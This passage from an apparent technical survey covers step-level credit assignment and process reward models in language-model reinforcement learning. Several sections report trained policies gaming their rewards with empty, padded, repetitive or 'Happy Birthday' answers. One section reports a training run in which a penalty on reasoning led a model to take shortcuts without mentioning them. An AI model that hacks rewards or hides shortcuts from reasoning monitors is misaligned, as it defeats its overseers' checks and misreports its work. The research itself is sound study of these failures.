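The results are clearer on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems. SRPO reached a higher pass rate than GRPO and RRPO and matched their earlier pass rates two to three times faster. Training and testing used the same 383 problems with different unit tests, so the result is weak evidence of how SRPO performs on new problems. For the same number of updates, SRPO took 1.5 times as long to train as GRPO, because SRPO can't generate the new endings until the policy has located the error.

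The researchers used a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, to locate the errors. About half of SRPO's resets came at or before the step where Claude placed the failure. At least one of four endings succeeded for 28.7 percent of these prefixes, compared with 16.3 percent of prefixes that already contained the error.

Even with SRPO, most reset groups gave no training signal because all four new endings had the same result. This happened in 87.5 percent of groups at the first update and 65.6 percent at the eleventh and last. Over the same period, the share of new endings that passed rose from 3.9 to 12.5 percent.

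### What a branch compares

Zhang proves that branching measures a step's credit without bias if both branches start from the same state and continue under the same rules. The credit still depends on what the step is compared with, which differs among the methods above. VinePPO compares a step with the policy's average next step, while SPO's tree compares a segment with the few others sampled at the same point. SRPO compares whole endings, so a good step in a failed ending is still penalized.

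Uneven branching can distort the averages. Suppose the model chooses methods A and B equally often, and they succeed with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, so the true starting value is 0.5. If a tree contains one answer through A and four through B, the expected average over the five answers is (0.8 + 4 × 0.2)/5 = 0.32. Averaging within each method first gives an expected value of (0.8 + 0.2)/2 = 0.5.

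*OPTS-TTPO* (2026) derives weights that correct for any uneven branching, as long as the decision to branch depends only on the text so far. If the search adds branches in response to earlier results, the gradient can become biased. *PTGPO* (2026) also builds trees from shared sequences of actions and credits each action with the change in average return. It caps the depth of the trees, partly to limit how much credit accumulates.

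Supplying the same text again does not exactly restore the model's earlier state. A model caches intermediate results for every token as it writes. Feeding the text back recomputes these results in a different order, and rounding makes the probabilities slightly different. This can change one sampled token and then everything after it.

Matteson (2026), in *Re-feeding Is Not Replaying*, compared this procedure with resuming from the saved cache. Resuming reproduced the log-probability just after the branch point exactly in 61 to 94 percent of cases, depending on the setup, while feeding the text back did so in only 2.6 to 5.7 percent. Zhang recommends running identical branches several times to measure this noise. (Tools add the further problem of restoring files or web pages, which a later section covers.)

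Rounding probably affects VinePPO's averages much less than sampling error, which is 0.13 to 0.17 in the example. It matters more when a method changes one token and attributes any difference between two continuations to that change.

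## Three meanings of a good step: correct, promising and useful

A process reward is a score for an intermediate step of an answer. Researchers use the term for three quantities, and a step can score high on one and low on another. Correctness is whether the step is true and follows from the text before it. Promise is the value after the step, which many papers call the step's Q-value. Progress is the step's advantage, or how much the step changed the chance of success.

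The steps below come from the three-step example, except for the slip, which assumes a value of 0.95 beforehand.

| Step | Correct? | Promise | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restates the question before choosing a method | Yes | 0.5 | 0 |
| Picks method B, which is valid but error-prone | Yes | 0.2 | −0.3 |
| Makes a slip that the policy usually notices and repairs | No | 0.9 | −0.05 |
| Accurately copies out a result that is already wrong | Yes | 0 | 0 |

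The only incorrect step has the highest promise. Restating the question and copying out a wrong result are both correct steps that make zero progress, and the second is part of an attempt that has no hope of succeeding.

Developers train a process reward model (PRM) to predict a label for each step, so the labeling method determines which of the three quantities the model learns.

### Labels from people

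The best-known human labels come from OpenAI. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) had people mark each step of a model's solutions to MATH problems as positive, negative or neutral. Neutral covered ambiguous cases, such as picking method B, which is valid but a poor idea. The dataset, PRM800K, has 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions.

The labels stop at the first incorrect step, so compared with a reliable verdict on the whole solution, they add only the location of the first mistake, and nothing if the solution is correct. To make the labels more informative, the researchers mostly chose solutions that their current PRM had rated highly but that had wrong final answers. In a simulation, this was about 2.6 times as data-efficient as choosing solutions at random.

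The PRM predicts the probability that each step is correct, and the solution's score is the product of these probabilities. Ten steps at 0.95 give a score of 0.60, but lowering one of them to 0.1 reduces the score to 0.06.

The researchers tested the PRM with best-of-N selection, which samples N answers to a problem and submits the one with the highest score. The PRM's choices were correct on 78.2 percent of 500 MATH problems. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, with 100 sampled solutions per question, the PRM reached 72.9 percent, against 63.8 percent for a reward model trained on final answers and 61.3 percent for majority voting.

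The two reward models were trained on different solutions, so the comparison was not clean. In a smaller experiment, the large PRM replaced the human labelers, and all the new reward models were trained on the same solutions. Step labels beat outcome labels at every dataset size. However, these results concern only choosing among finished answers, and the model that wrote the solutions was never trained on the scores.

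### Labels from sampled continuations

Human labels are expensive, so *Math-Shepherd* (2023) replaced them with a measurement much like VinePPO's. A separate model completes the solution eight times from the end of each step. The soft label is the share of completions that reach the right answer, which estimates the step's promise under that model. The hard label is 1 if any completion succeeds and 0 otherwise.

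If each completion succeeds with probability v, a step gets a positive hard label with probability

1 − (1 − v)⁸

Method B, where v = 0.2, has an 83 percent chance of getting a positive label. The slip that the policy repairs nine times in ten is also almost certain to get one. But on a problem so hard that completions succeed only 1 percent of the time, a correct step gets a negative label 92 percent of the time.

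The hard labels still produced a useful scorer. When Mistral-7B was trained with PPO, rewarding each step raised its accuracy on MATH from 28.6 to 33.0 percent, while a learned outcome reward raised it to 31.3 percent. On GSM8K, accuracy rose from 77.9 percent to 84.1 percent with step rewards and to 81.8 percent with the outcome reward.

Luo, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision*, reduced the sampling needed to produce the labels with a method called OmegaPRM. It samples completions from the middle of a wrong solution. If any reaches the correct answer, the method looks for the first error in the second half, and otherwise in the first half. Repeating this locates the error in a 16-step solution by testing four prefixes instead of 16. The method also stores the completions in a tree so it can search them for errors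 too. Luo and colleagues collected more than 1.5 million labels this way.

The search assumes that completions never recover from an error and that at least one succeeds after every sound step. Suppose a solution contains a repairable error at step 3 and a fatal one at step 12. Completions from step 8 will sometimes succeed, so the search moves to the second half of the solution and labels step 3 as correct.

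### What continuation labels get wrong

Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, compared continuation labels with human labels and labels from a model judge, a 72-billion-parameter language model that read each solution and labeled its steps directly. They trained the same 7-billion-parameter model on each kind of label.

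The tests were best-of-8 selection and ProcessBench, in which a scorer must find the first wrong step in a solution or report that there is none. The ProcessBench score is the harmonic mean of accuracy on flawed solutions and accuracy on sound ones, averaged over four problem sets.

| Source of labels | Training solutions | Best-of-8 | ProcessBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuations, *Math-Shepherd* data | 440,000 | 64.3 | 28.9 |
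| Continuations, new data | 860,000 | 65.9 | 40.1 |
| Model judge, same new data | 860,000 | 65.3 | 46.5 |
| People, PRM800K | 264,000 | 64.9 | 56.5 |

Human labels gave by far the best error detection, with the least data. On the new data, continuation labels produced the best selector but a poor error detector. None of these selectors beat majority voting, which scored 66.2.

Problem difficulty explains part of the weakness. On ProcessBench's easy GSM8K problems, the model trained on the new continuation labels scored 74.0, while the model trained on human labels scored 68.2. On the olympiad problems from Omni-MATH, the continuation-label model scored only 19.8, compared with 44.3 for the human-label model. It accepted only 54 percent of the fully correct Omni-MATH solutions, while the judge-trained model accepted 95 percent. We would expect this if completions often fail on hard problems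 even after correct steps. The model trained on *Math-Shepherd*'s easier problems had the opposite fault. It accepted 95 percent of correct solutions but found only 4 percent of errors.

Best-of-N evaluation rewards choosing any correct answer, however bad the reasoning. A PRM can therefore do worse on it by correctly giving a low score to a solution that reaches the right answer through wrong steps. On solutions of this kind in ProcessBench, the PRM trained on *Math-Shepherd*'s labels found the error in an average of 3.8 percent, compared with 38.2 percent for the one trained on PRM800K. Several open PRMs also gave their lowest score to the last step in more than 40 percent of solutions. Since the lowest score largely decides the ranking, these PRMs behaved much like outcome models.

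Multiplying step scores, the usual way to combine them, also assumes that they measure correctness. In the three-step example, a successful solution through A has values of 0.8, 1 and 1 after its steps, and one through B has 0.2, 1 and 1. The products are 0.8 and 0.2, although both answers are right. Using only the last value gives both solutions a score of 1. Zhang and colleagues found that using the last score worked much better for PRMs trained on continuations.

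To fix this, they kept a solution only if the judge and the continuations agreed on where the first error was. This discarded about 60 percent of the data, but error detection was no worse than with the judge's labels alone. The final 7-billion-parameter PRM, trained on a larger filtered set, scored 73.5 on ProcessBench and 67.6 on best-of-8, where it slightly beat voting. OpenAI's o1-mini, a general reasoning model with no special training for the task, scored 87.9 on ProcessBench when asked to find the errors. *SCAN* (2025) still uses continuations but tries to reduce their noise and the compute they require.

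### Measuring progress under a different policy

Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, argue that step scores should measure whether a step makes success more likely, not whether it is correct, because a policy may need to take a trivial or even wrong step to discover an answer.

Promise alone is a poor criterion for beam search, which extends several partial solutions at once and keeps only the best after each step. Suppose one step lowers a solution's value from 0.60 to 0.55, and another raises a different solution's value from 0.20 to 0.40. Choosing by promise, the value after the step, favors the first solution even though its step did harm. Giving some weight to progress, the change in value, helps keep the second solution in the beam, so the search doesn't narrow too early.

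Promise is worse as a training reward. A strong model might succeed 95 percent of the time after a sentence that only repeats the question. If each such sentence earns 0.95, ten of them earn 9.5, whereas a progress reward would give each one 0. Setlur and colleagues trained policies on promise scores from strong models, and those policies learned only to rephrase the question.

For training, they give each step the credit

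Q_π + α · A_μ

where Q_π is the step's promise under the policy π, A_μ is its progress under a second policy μ, called the prover, and α sets the weight of progress. The outcome reward supplies the first term.

The prover has to differ from the policy. Q_π equals V_π + A_π, and V_π is only a baseline, so using the policy as its own prover gives an average update of (1 + α) · A_π, which is the ordinary update with a larger step size.

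A prover that always succeeds is no help either, because no step can change its chances, and the same is true of one that always fails. One way to adjust a prover's strength is to let the policy make K attempts and keep a correct one if there is any. A step with promise q then has promise 1 − (1 − q)^K under the prover. The table shows the resulting difference in progress between a better and a worse step:

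| Prover | Promise 0.8 or 0.2 | Promise 0.08 or 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| The policy itself | 0.60 | 0.06 |
| Best of 4 attempts | 0.41 | 0.21 |
| Best of 32 | 0.001 | 0.45 |
| Best of 256 | about 0 | 0.006 |

The best-of-32 prover separates the steps more than seven times as clearly as the policy does on the harder problem, but barely separates them on the easier one. This is consistent with a theorem in the paper. The guaranteed improvement grows with the variance of the prover's advantages across the policy's possible steps and shrinks if the prover ranks those steps in the opposite order from the policy, so a prover weaker than the policy can help.

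The experiments used scorers trained to predict progress, and tested them on MATH with Gemma models of 2 to 27 billion parameters. Beam search with these scores was over 8 percent more accurate than best-of-N with an outcome model, and 1.5 to 5 times as compute-efficient. For the 2-billion-parameter model, a best-of-4 prover worked better than best-of-2 or best-of-32.

In reinforcement learning, progress rewards raised accuracy by more than 7 percent over outcome rewards alone, for both the 2- and 9-billion-parameter models. Training with progress rewards also reached the same accuracy in about one-sixth as many iterations, though this count excludes the sampling needed to train the scorer. The 2-billion-parameter prover was the better choice for both models, even though each model surpassed it within a few updates.

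### Why progress is a safer reward than promise

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, prove that maximizing the total of any policy's advantages leads to the same best policy as maximizing the original reward. Let J(π) be the expected reward of policy π. If each step earns its advantage under another policy μ, the expected total for π is

J(π) − J(μ)

Subtracting J(μ) doesn't change which π is best, because J(μ) is the same for every π. For language models, the subtraction comes from the telescoping sum in the first section, where the advantages in an answer add up to its reward minus the starting value, even when the values belong to another policy. An approximate advantage function also works, though performance drops by an amount that depends on the function's error and on how well its training data covers what the new policy does.

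Q-values have no such guarantee. In the paper's counterexample, a solver picks one of two routes and then finishes well or badly. The reference policy μ takes route 1 and always finishes badly, so under μ, route 1 has a promise of 0 and route 2 has a promise of 1/2.

| Path | True reward | Sum of Q-values | Sum of advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Route 1, good finish | 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 |
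| Route 1, bad finish | 0 | 0 + 0 = 0 | 0 + 0 = 0 |
| Route 2, good finish | 2/3 | 1/2 + 2/3 = 7/6 | 1/2 + 1/6 = 2/3 |
| Route 2, bad finish | 1/2 | 1/2 + 1/2 = 1 | 1/2 + 0 = 1/2 |

Q-values favor route 2 with a good finish, which loses a third of the available reward, because they count the prospects of route 2 twice, once when the solver picks it and again at the finish. The advantages reproduce the true rewards exactly because μ earns 0.

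This is a case of a more general result by Ng, Harada and Russell from 1999, known as potential-based shaping. Let Φ be any function that assigns a number to each state. Adding the change in Φ to the reward at every step leaves the best policy unchanged:

R′ = R + γ · Φ(sₜ₊₁) − Φ(sₜ)

where γ is the discount factor. With γ = 1, the intermediate terms cancel and only Φ(end) − Φ(start) remains. The start is the same for every answer to a given prompt, so the ranking of answers stays the same as long as Φ is also the same for every finished answer, usually zero. Advantages under μ are what we get by setting Φ to μ's value function before the end and to zero at the end. By contrast, the flawed scorer in the first section added a point for picking method B and never took it back, so it changed which policy was best.

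The guarantee applies when training maximizes the sum of the step rewards. If each step's credit includes all the progress from that step to the end, the credit adds up to R − V_μ(sₜ). The prover's value is then only a baseline, and the average update is the same as with the outcome reward.

Setlur and colleagues instead credit a step with only its own progress, which does change the average update. This lets the policy learn from a useful step in a failed answer, but it can also mislead the policy. Suppose the solver above has learned to finish well on both routes. Route 1 is then worth 1 and route 2 is worth 2/3, but progress under μ adds α/2 to route 2. If α is above 2/3, the combined credit wrongly favors route 2. Setlur and colleagues warn of this conflict between prover and policy in their theorem.

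### Tying step scores to the final answer

Two designs from 2026 build a link to the outcome into the scorer. Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Process to Outcome*, introduce conditional reward modeling. Their model predicts h(t), the probability that step t ruins the solution, given that no earlier step did. The probability that the solution is still sound after t steps is

S(t) = (1 − h(1)) · (1 − h(2)) · … · (1 − h(t))

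Each step earns log(1 − h(t)). For h = 0.05, 0.5 and 0.05, the rewards are −0.05, −0.69 and −0.05. They add up to log 0.45, and 0.45 is the predicted chance that the whole solution is right. No step can earn more than zero, so padding an answer with empty sentences can't raise its total. (The next section covers PRMs that do reward padding.)

The researchers derive this reward from potential-based shaping with Φ = log S(t). But the final value of Φ differs between answers, so the shaping guarantee doesn't apply. Without an answer check, the policy maximizes the model's own estimate of correctness, which may be wrong.

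The model learns from *Math-Shepherd*'s labels and so inherits some of their noise, but the labels raise accuracy considerably. Best-of-128 accuracy on MATH-500 was 38.2 percent without any error locations, 47.6 percent with locations for a tenth of the eligible data, and 56.6 percent with locations for all of it.

A 7-billion-parameter model trained by reinforcement learning scored 77.8 percent on MATH-500 with conditional rewards alone and 76.2 percent with a final-answer check. On AIME 2024, it scored 43.3 percent with conditional rewards and 30.0 percent with the final-answer check, a difference of only four problems because the test has 30. Combining the two rewards lowered the AIME score from 43.3 to 33.3 percent.

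Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, try to learn correctness from final answers alone, with no continuations. Their method, learnable credit assignment, treats a solution as wrong if any step is wrong. The model gives each prefix a probability pₜ of containing an error, and training compares a weighted average of these probabilities with whether the final answer was wrong:

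p = Σₜ wₜ · pₜ, where wₜ is proportional to e^(pₜ/α)

Here α controls how much extra weight the average gives to suspicious prefixes. For probabilities of 0.1, 0.1, 0.9 and 0.9 and α = 1, the result is 0.65, between the plain average of 0.5 and the maximum of 0.9. The maximum would match the weakest-link rule exactly, but training with it produced a model that scored only the finished solution. With the weighted average, every prefix influences training.

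On ProcessBench, this method scored 40.2 with a 7-billion-parameter model, compared with 27.8 for *Math-Shepherd*'s continuation labels and 38.1 for the best competing method. The researchers chose α using one of the four ProcessBench sets, so the method used some step labels. Its score is also well below the 56.5 that Qwen's researchers obtained from human labels with the same starting model.

The method's central assumption fails when faulty reasoning leads to a correct answer, because training then treats every step as sound. The main analysis also leaves out solutions in which the model corrects its own mistakes, which current reasoning models often do. The researchers did not use the scores for reinforcement learning.

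## What happens when the policy is trained on step scores

A process reward model (PRM) can be good at picking the best of several finished answers and still be a bad reward for training. In best-of-8 selection, the PRM scores eight answers from a fixed policy, whereas in training, every update moves the policy toward whatever the PRM scores highly. If the PRM overrates one odd answer in a thousand, selection hardly suffers, but training can make such answers common.

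DeepSeek's researchers tried PRMs while developing R1 and gave them up. *DeepSeek-R1* explains that general reasoning is hard to divide into steps, and that it is hard to tell whether a step is correct. Automatic labels may be unreliable, and people can't label enough steps by hand. The researchers also concluded that a learned PRM "inevitably leads to reward hacking", and that retraining it takes extra computation and complicates the whole procedure. They still considered PRMs good at reranking answers and guiding a search. The paper gives no measurements from these attempts and cautions that their failure doesn't rule out the approach.

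Later experiments mostly support the worry about hacking. They also trace part of the problem to the way training combines the step scores.

### Adding up the scores or taking the lowest

Suppose a PRM gives the four steps of a failed answer scores of 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and −1. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a step's credit is the sum of all rewards from that step onward, minus a baseline. Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, replace the sum with the lowest remaining score in a method called PURE. Without the baseline, the two rules give:

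| Step | Score | Sum from here on | PURE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0 | −1 |
| 3 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −1 |
| 4 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

Summing encourages the first step of a failed answer. That alone need not be a mistake, since a good opening can deserve credit even if a later step goes wrong. The bigger problem is which complete answers score best:

| Answer | Sum | Minimum |
|---|---|---|
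| Three sound steps, then a wrong one | 0.5 | −1 |
| The same, with six filler steps scored 0.5 each | 3.5 | −1 |
| Three sound steps, then a sound final one | 2 | 0.5 |
| Three sound steps, then nothing | 1.5 | 0.5 |

When step scores are summed, a failed solution padded with extra steps can score higher than a correct one. Exact advantages avoid this problem because the intermediate values cancel, leaving the reward minus the starting value however many steps there are. Correctness scores don't cancel, so extra steps can raise the total.

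Using the minimum step score removes the reward for padding, but it also removes the incentive to finish. If the last step is right with probability p, an answer that includes it gets an average reward of 0.5p − (1 − p), which is never more than the 0.5 for stopping early. With the sum, finishing raises the average reward whenever p is above 2/3. The minimum can also penalize an error that the model later corrects as heavily as a fatal one, if the PRM gives both the same low score.

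PURE gets the minimum from ordinary training code by multiplying each score rᵢ by a weight before the code adds up the scores:

wᵢ = e^(−rᵢ/T) / Σⱼ e^(−rⱼ/T)

Low scores get the most weight. At T = 0.1, the value used in the experiments, the three scores of 0.5 in the example share about a millionth of the total weight, and the score of −1 gets the rest. Steps after the lowest-scoring one get almost no credit, because they no longer affect the minimum.

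### What PURE achieved

Cheng and colleagues trained their PRM on PRM800K, the human step labels described in the previous section. Given 1,024 answers to each MATH problem, the PRM picked a correct one 62.6 percent of the time, compared with 57.4 percent for majority voting.

When the researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the sum of this PRM's step scores, the run collapsed at training step 25. By training step 80, average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks was around 30 percent, below the untrained model's 39.5 percent. Adding an answer check on a tenth of the problems did not prevent the collapse.

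Taking the minimum made training much more stable. The researchers trained three models on about 8,000 MATH problems, using an answer check, the PRM, or the PRM plus an answer check on a tenth of the problems. The table shows average accuracy on the five benchmarks.

| Model | Before training | Answer check | PRM | PRM and 10% answer checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6 | 43.8 | 45.6 | 47.6 |
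| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5 | 48.3 | 48.3 | 53.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5 | 40.6 | 40.3 | 43.3 |

(The paper gives 49.3 for Qwen2.5-Math-7B with the PRM alone, but its five benchmark scores average 48.3.)

The PRM alone roughly matched the answer check. Training with the PRM took only about 30 percent as many steps to reach the same accuracy on MATH-500, not counting the work of collecting human labels and training the PRM.

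The combination did best with all three models, but its most impressive result, an average lead of 5 points with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, comes mostly from AMC23, a set of 40 competition problems. The combination scored 82.5 percent on AMC23 and the other two methods scored 60 percent, which accounts for 4.5 of the 5 points. Its lead on the other four benchmarks averaged about 0.6 points.

The scores also come from each run's best checkpoint, which makes the PRM look better. Every run that used only the PRM ended in reward hacking. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, this happened at step 270, when the PRM's reward rose while the share of correct answers fell sharply.

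### How the policies cheated

Cheng and colleagues describe three kinds of hacking, each with its own cause.

| What the policy learned to write | Why it earned a high reward | What helped |
|---|---|---|
| Plans for solving the problem, but no solution | Planning steps had high scores, and training added them up | Taking the minimum |
| The whole answer as one enormous step | The baseline penalized answers with more steps | A baseline spread over tokens |
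| "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing | The PRM scored each step without seeing whether anything followed | Checking some final answers |

Subtracting an average reward per step can favor answers with fewer steps. Suppose the other answers in a group each have five steps and a total reward of 0.5, or 0.1 per step. If training subtracts this 0.1 for every step, an answer with a total reward of 0.5 gets a credit of 0.4 when it has one step, 0 when it has five and −0.5 when it has ten. The policy therefore learns to stop dividing its answers into steps, which leaves the PRM with no separate steps to compare.

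Checking final answers does not fully prevent the policy from exploiting the PRM either. In a run that doubled the PRM rewards and checked answers on some problems, the policy began to produce long, repetitive answers that the checker accepted as correct. The PRM did not penalize the repetition, which was absent from its training data. Training collapsed within five updates. The researchers gave repetitive answers a reward of zero, but the policy learned to repeat itself in ways their detector missed.

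### High rewards with almost no correct answers

In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) tested two publicly available PRMs by training a policy on the PRMs' scores alone. They used GRPO, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model and the AIME 2024 problems.

One PRM, Skywork-o1-Open-PRM-1.5B, estimates the chance of success after each step, and the policy's reward was the estimate after the last step. The reward rose from about 0.1 to more than 0.8, but accuracy stayed near zero, peaking at 3 to 4 percent.

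To find out what the PRM was rewarding, the researchers reworded the trained policy's answers to AIME 2025 problems without changing the mathematics. Training had raised the average score of the policy's answers from 0.246 to 0.641, and rewording lowered it to 0.472. Style therefore accounted for 0.169 of the 0.395-point gain, or 43 percent. The other 57 percent came from the content of the answers, but the reasoning hadn't necessarily improved, since the policy still solved almost none of its training problems.

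The other PRM was Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, which had slightly beaten majority voting at selecting answers. The policy's reward was the lowest score this PRM gave to any step. Within 100 updates the reward reached 1.0 and accuracy fell to zero, because the policy had learned to answer every problem with only the sentence "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." That sentence contains no mistake, so the PRM scored it highly. The four-step example has the same incentive to stop early.

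The Qwen PRM had looked robust in a different test, but that test only added text to solutions, and a policy can also leave text out. The researchers searched for 100-token strings that would raise the scores of flawed solutions. On new problems, the best string raised the Skywork PRM's average score from 0.305 to 0.924 but lowered the Qwen PRM's from 0.287 to 0.245.

These experiments are an unusually hard test because AIME 2024 has only 30 problems and such a small policy rarely solves any of them, so training had few correct solutions to reinforce. With a stronger policy or easier problems, good solutions might have been the easiest way to earn a high score. *Reward Under Attack* shows that PRM scores can rise to nearly the maximum without any real improvement, but it doesn't show how often this would happen in larger training runs.

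### A PRM that held up in some runs

Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, got better results with a PRM trained without human labels or reference answers. They gave a 14-billion-parameter language model several solutions at once, with a plus or minus sign after each step. The PRM learned to place the first error in each solution where it made these signs most probable according to the language model. For comparison, they trained a second PRM on the same solutions with human labels.

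The unsupervised and supervised PRMs selected answers about equally well, with best-of-8 averages of 60.1 and 60.0 percent. They performed very differently as rewards, even though both used PURE's minimum. The researchers ran each combination three times, for up to 532 updates. The table shows average accuracy on three mathematics benchmarks, measured before any hacking began.

| Policy | Answer check | Supervised PRM | Unsupervised PRM |
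|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 43.2 | 45.8, then hacking | 47.3, no hacking |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 52.6 | Collapsed within 50 updates | 54.3, no hacking |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 47.7 | Collapsed around update 30 | 48.6, then hacking |

Using the unsupervised PRM alone did not lead to reward hacking with either mathematics model, which contradicts the view that it always does. With the general model, training failed at around update 100, when the policy learned to write one correct step and stop. Asked for the sum of the values of n for which |2n − 7| = 3, it correctly split the equation into two cases but did not solve them. The PRM gave this answer a score of 0.99. With the supervised PRM, the policy wrote empty or nearly empty answers instead.

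To find out why the two PRMs failed differently, the researchers trained a third with the supervised method, using labels from the unsupervised PRM. The policy hacked this one too, but by writing complete solutions as one long step instead of giving empty answers. The type of hacking therefore seems to depend more on the labels than on the training method. It is less clear why the unsupervised PRM's labels made the third PRM more robust.

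Accuracy at finding errors does not explain the unsupervised PRM's success. It averaged about 48 on ProcessBench, which tests whether a model can locate the first wrong step, while Cheng and colleagues' PRM scored 57.5 and was still vulnerable to hacking. Conditional reward modeling, described in the previous section, is another 2026 method that trained a policy successfully on step scores alone.

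### Which remedies work

Checking a tenth of the final answers is the least demanding remedy, but the evidence for it is mixed. Cheng and colleagues found that it kept training stable. In the experiments by Gadetsky and colleagues, training with the supervised PRM led to reward hacking in all three models even with these checks, and in the 1.5-billion-parameter model the hacking began earlier than it did without the checks.

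The remedy can fail. If a correct answer earns 1 extra point on a tenth of the problems, the checks add at most 0.1 to the average reward. The supervised PRM gave empty answers about 0.65. If it gave real solutions an average of 0.5, a policy that solved every problem would earn only 0.6, less than it would earn by writing nothing. Gadetsky and colleagues suggest checking more answers or giving the checks more weight, but they tested neither.

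Another option is to keep training the PRM on the policy's latest answers, so it can learn to detect new ways the policy exploits it. Cheng and colleagues consider this essential, and Yang and colleagues point to Cooper, a method that updates the policy and the reward model together. Continued training brings back the extra computation and complexity that DeepSeek's researchers wanted to avoid.

Developers can also look for weaknesses before training starts. In *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models*, Shihab and Afrin (2026) edited correct solutions to grade-school problems to make their answers wrong, then checked whether Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B scored the edited versions higher. Adding confident "verification" steps raised the score in 44 cases, by as much as 0.294, when a solution's score was the average of its step scores, but in only one case when it was the minimum.

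The difference follows from how the scores combine. If a solution has k steps with an average score of r, adding m steps with an average score of u changes the overall average by

(m / (k + m)) · (u − r)

Adding steps raises the average score whenever the new steps score higher on average than the old ones. Adding four steps scored 0.5 to the earlier example raises its average from 0.125 to 0.3125. Adding steps can't raise the minimum score, but deleting or rewriting the worst step can.

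Fine-tuning the PRM on the successful edits reduced the success rate of new attacks from 14.8 percent to between 3.7 and 7.4 percent, without making the PRM worse at choosing among four answers. However, Shihab and Afrin prove that repairing most types of failure does not limit how severe the worst remaining type can be. In a simulation with 576 types, repairing 96 percent of them left one that was 62 percent as severe as the original worst. A single such weakness may be enough for a policy to exploit during training. The study tested only edited solutions and did not train a policy against the repaired PRM.

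### Penalizing what the model writes in its reasoning

Rewards on intermediate text can also make that text less informative. Developers read a model's written reasoning, or have another model read it, partly to catch shortcuts that the final answer doesn't reveal. If training penalizes reasoning that mentions a shortcut, the policy can avoid the penalty by giving up the shortcut or by using it without mentioning it.

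Suppose an honest attempt earns an average reward of 0.5 and a shortcut earns 1, with a penalty of 0.8 if the reasoning mentions the shortcut. A shortcut that the reasoning mentions then earns 0.2, less than an honest attempt, while an unmentioned one still earns 1. Training therefore favors taking the shortcut without mentioning it.

Google found evidence of this effect in a small training run that was not part of any released model. A penalty meant to discourage shortcuts had accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. Google described the case when it released Gemini 4 Argon, in a post by Dragan and Popa (2026), *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, and in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, a series of forum posts, quotes the main figures from the report:

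| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Language about shortcuts in the reasoning | Down 61% |
| Signs of shortcuts in the solutions | Up 26% |
| Share of shortcuts taken without mention | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

If the signs in the solutions are a good guide to the true number, shortcuts that the model didn't mention in its reasoning became about four times as common. Anyone who read only the reasoning would have concluded that the model was taking far fewer shortcuts. In a comparable run where the penalty no longer applied to the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, which suggests that the penalty caused the change.

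The result comes from one small run with a penalty for shortcuts, so it doesn't show that rewarding correct mathematical steps would have the same effect. But the incentive is similar whenever a score depends on how the model describes its work and the model can change the description without changing the work.

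## Token-level credit from probabilities

A language model computes a probability for every token it writes. Several methods use these probabilities to assign credit to individual tokens, without step labels or extra continuations. Some only scale the credit from the final outcome up or down for each token, without changing its sign. Others produce signed credit, which can reward one token and penalize another in the same answer.

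GRPO assigns −0.58 to every step of the failed rollout that picks method A and then miscalculates. Weighting the steps can shrink the penalty for picking A, but turning that penalty into a reward requires signed credit.

### Training only on uncertain tokens

The most common weight is based on entropy, which measures how undecided the policy is about the next token:

Hₜ = −Σᵥ π(v | sₜ) · log π(v | sₜ)

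The sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. Entropy is 0 when the policy assigns all probability to one token, 0.50 for an 80/20 split between two tokens, and 0.69 for an even split.

*Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (Wang, Yu et al., 2025) measured the entropy of more than a million tokens that Qwen3-8B wrote while solving AIME problems. About half had entropy below 0.01, and a fifth had entropy above 0.672. The high-entropy tokens were often words such as "wait", "however" and "suppose", which can turn the reasoning in a new direction. Most low-entropy tokens completed a word, a formula or a piece of code.

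The researchers then trained models on only the 20 percent of tokens with the highest entropy in each batch and compared them with models trained on all tokens using DAPO, a variant of GRPO. The averages below cover six mathematics benchmarks.

| Base model | Average, all tokens | Average, top 20% | AIME 2025, all tokens | AIME 2025, top 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 53.7 | 54.2 | 25.4 | 26.3 |
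| Qwen3-14B | 61.4 | 64.4 | 38.1 | 42.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | 66.6 | 70.7 | 45.6 | 56.7 |

Training the 8-billion-parameter model on the other 80 percent of tokens gave much worse results. The mask also made answers 24 to 61 percent longer, so part of the gain may come from more reasoning per problem.

*EP-GRPO* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested the importance of these tokens more directly by randomly replacing 5 percent of the tokens in each of 2,460 correct solutions to MATH problems. Replacing the highest-entropy tokens reduced accuracy more than 3.5 times as much as replacing the lowest-entropy ones.

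Still, a choice can have high entropy without affecting the result, as when the policy is evenly split between "so" and "thus". In the three-step example, a threshold of 0.672 would keep the choice of method and drop the calculation, even though miscalculating after method A has the largest advantage, in absolute value, of any step.

In a later paper, *Not only where, But when*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) found no benefit from a fixed mask when they trained Qwen3-4B, which already scored 71 percent on AIME 2024. The table shows the model's average score on four mathematics benchmarks.

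| Tokens used for training | Average |
|---|---|
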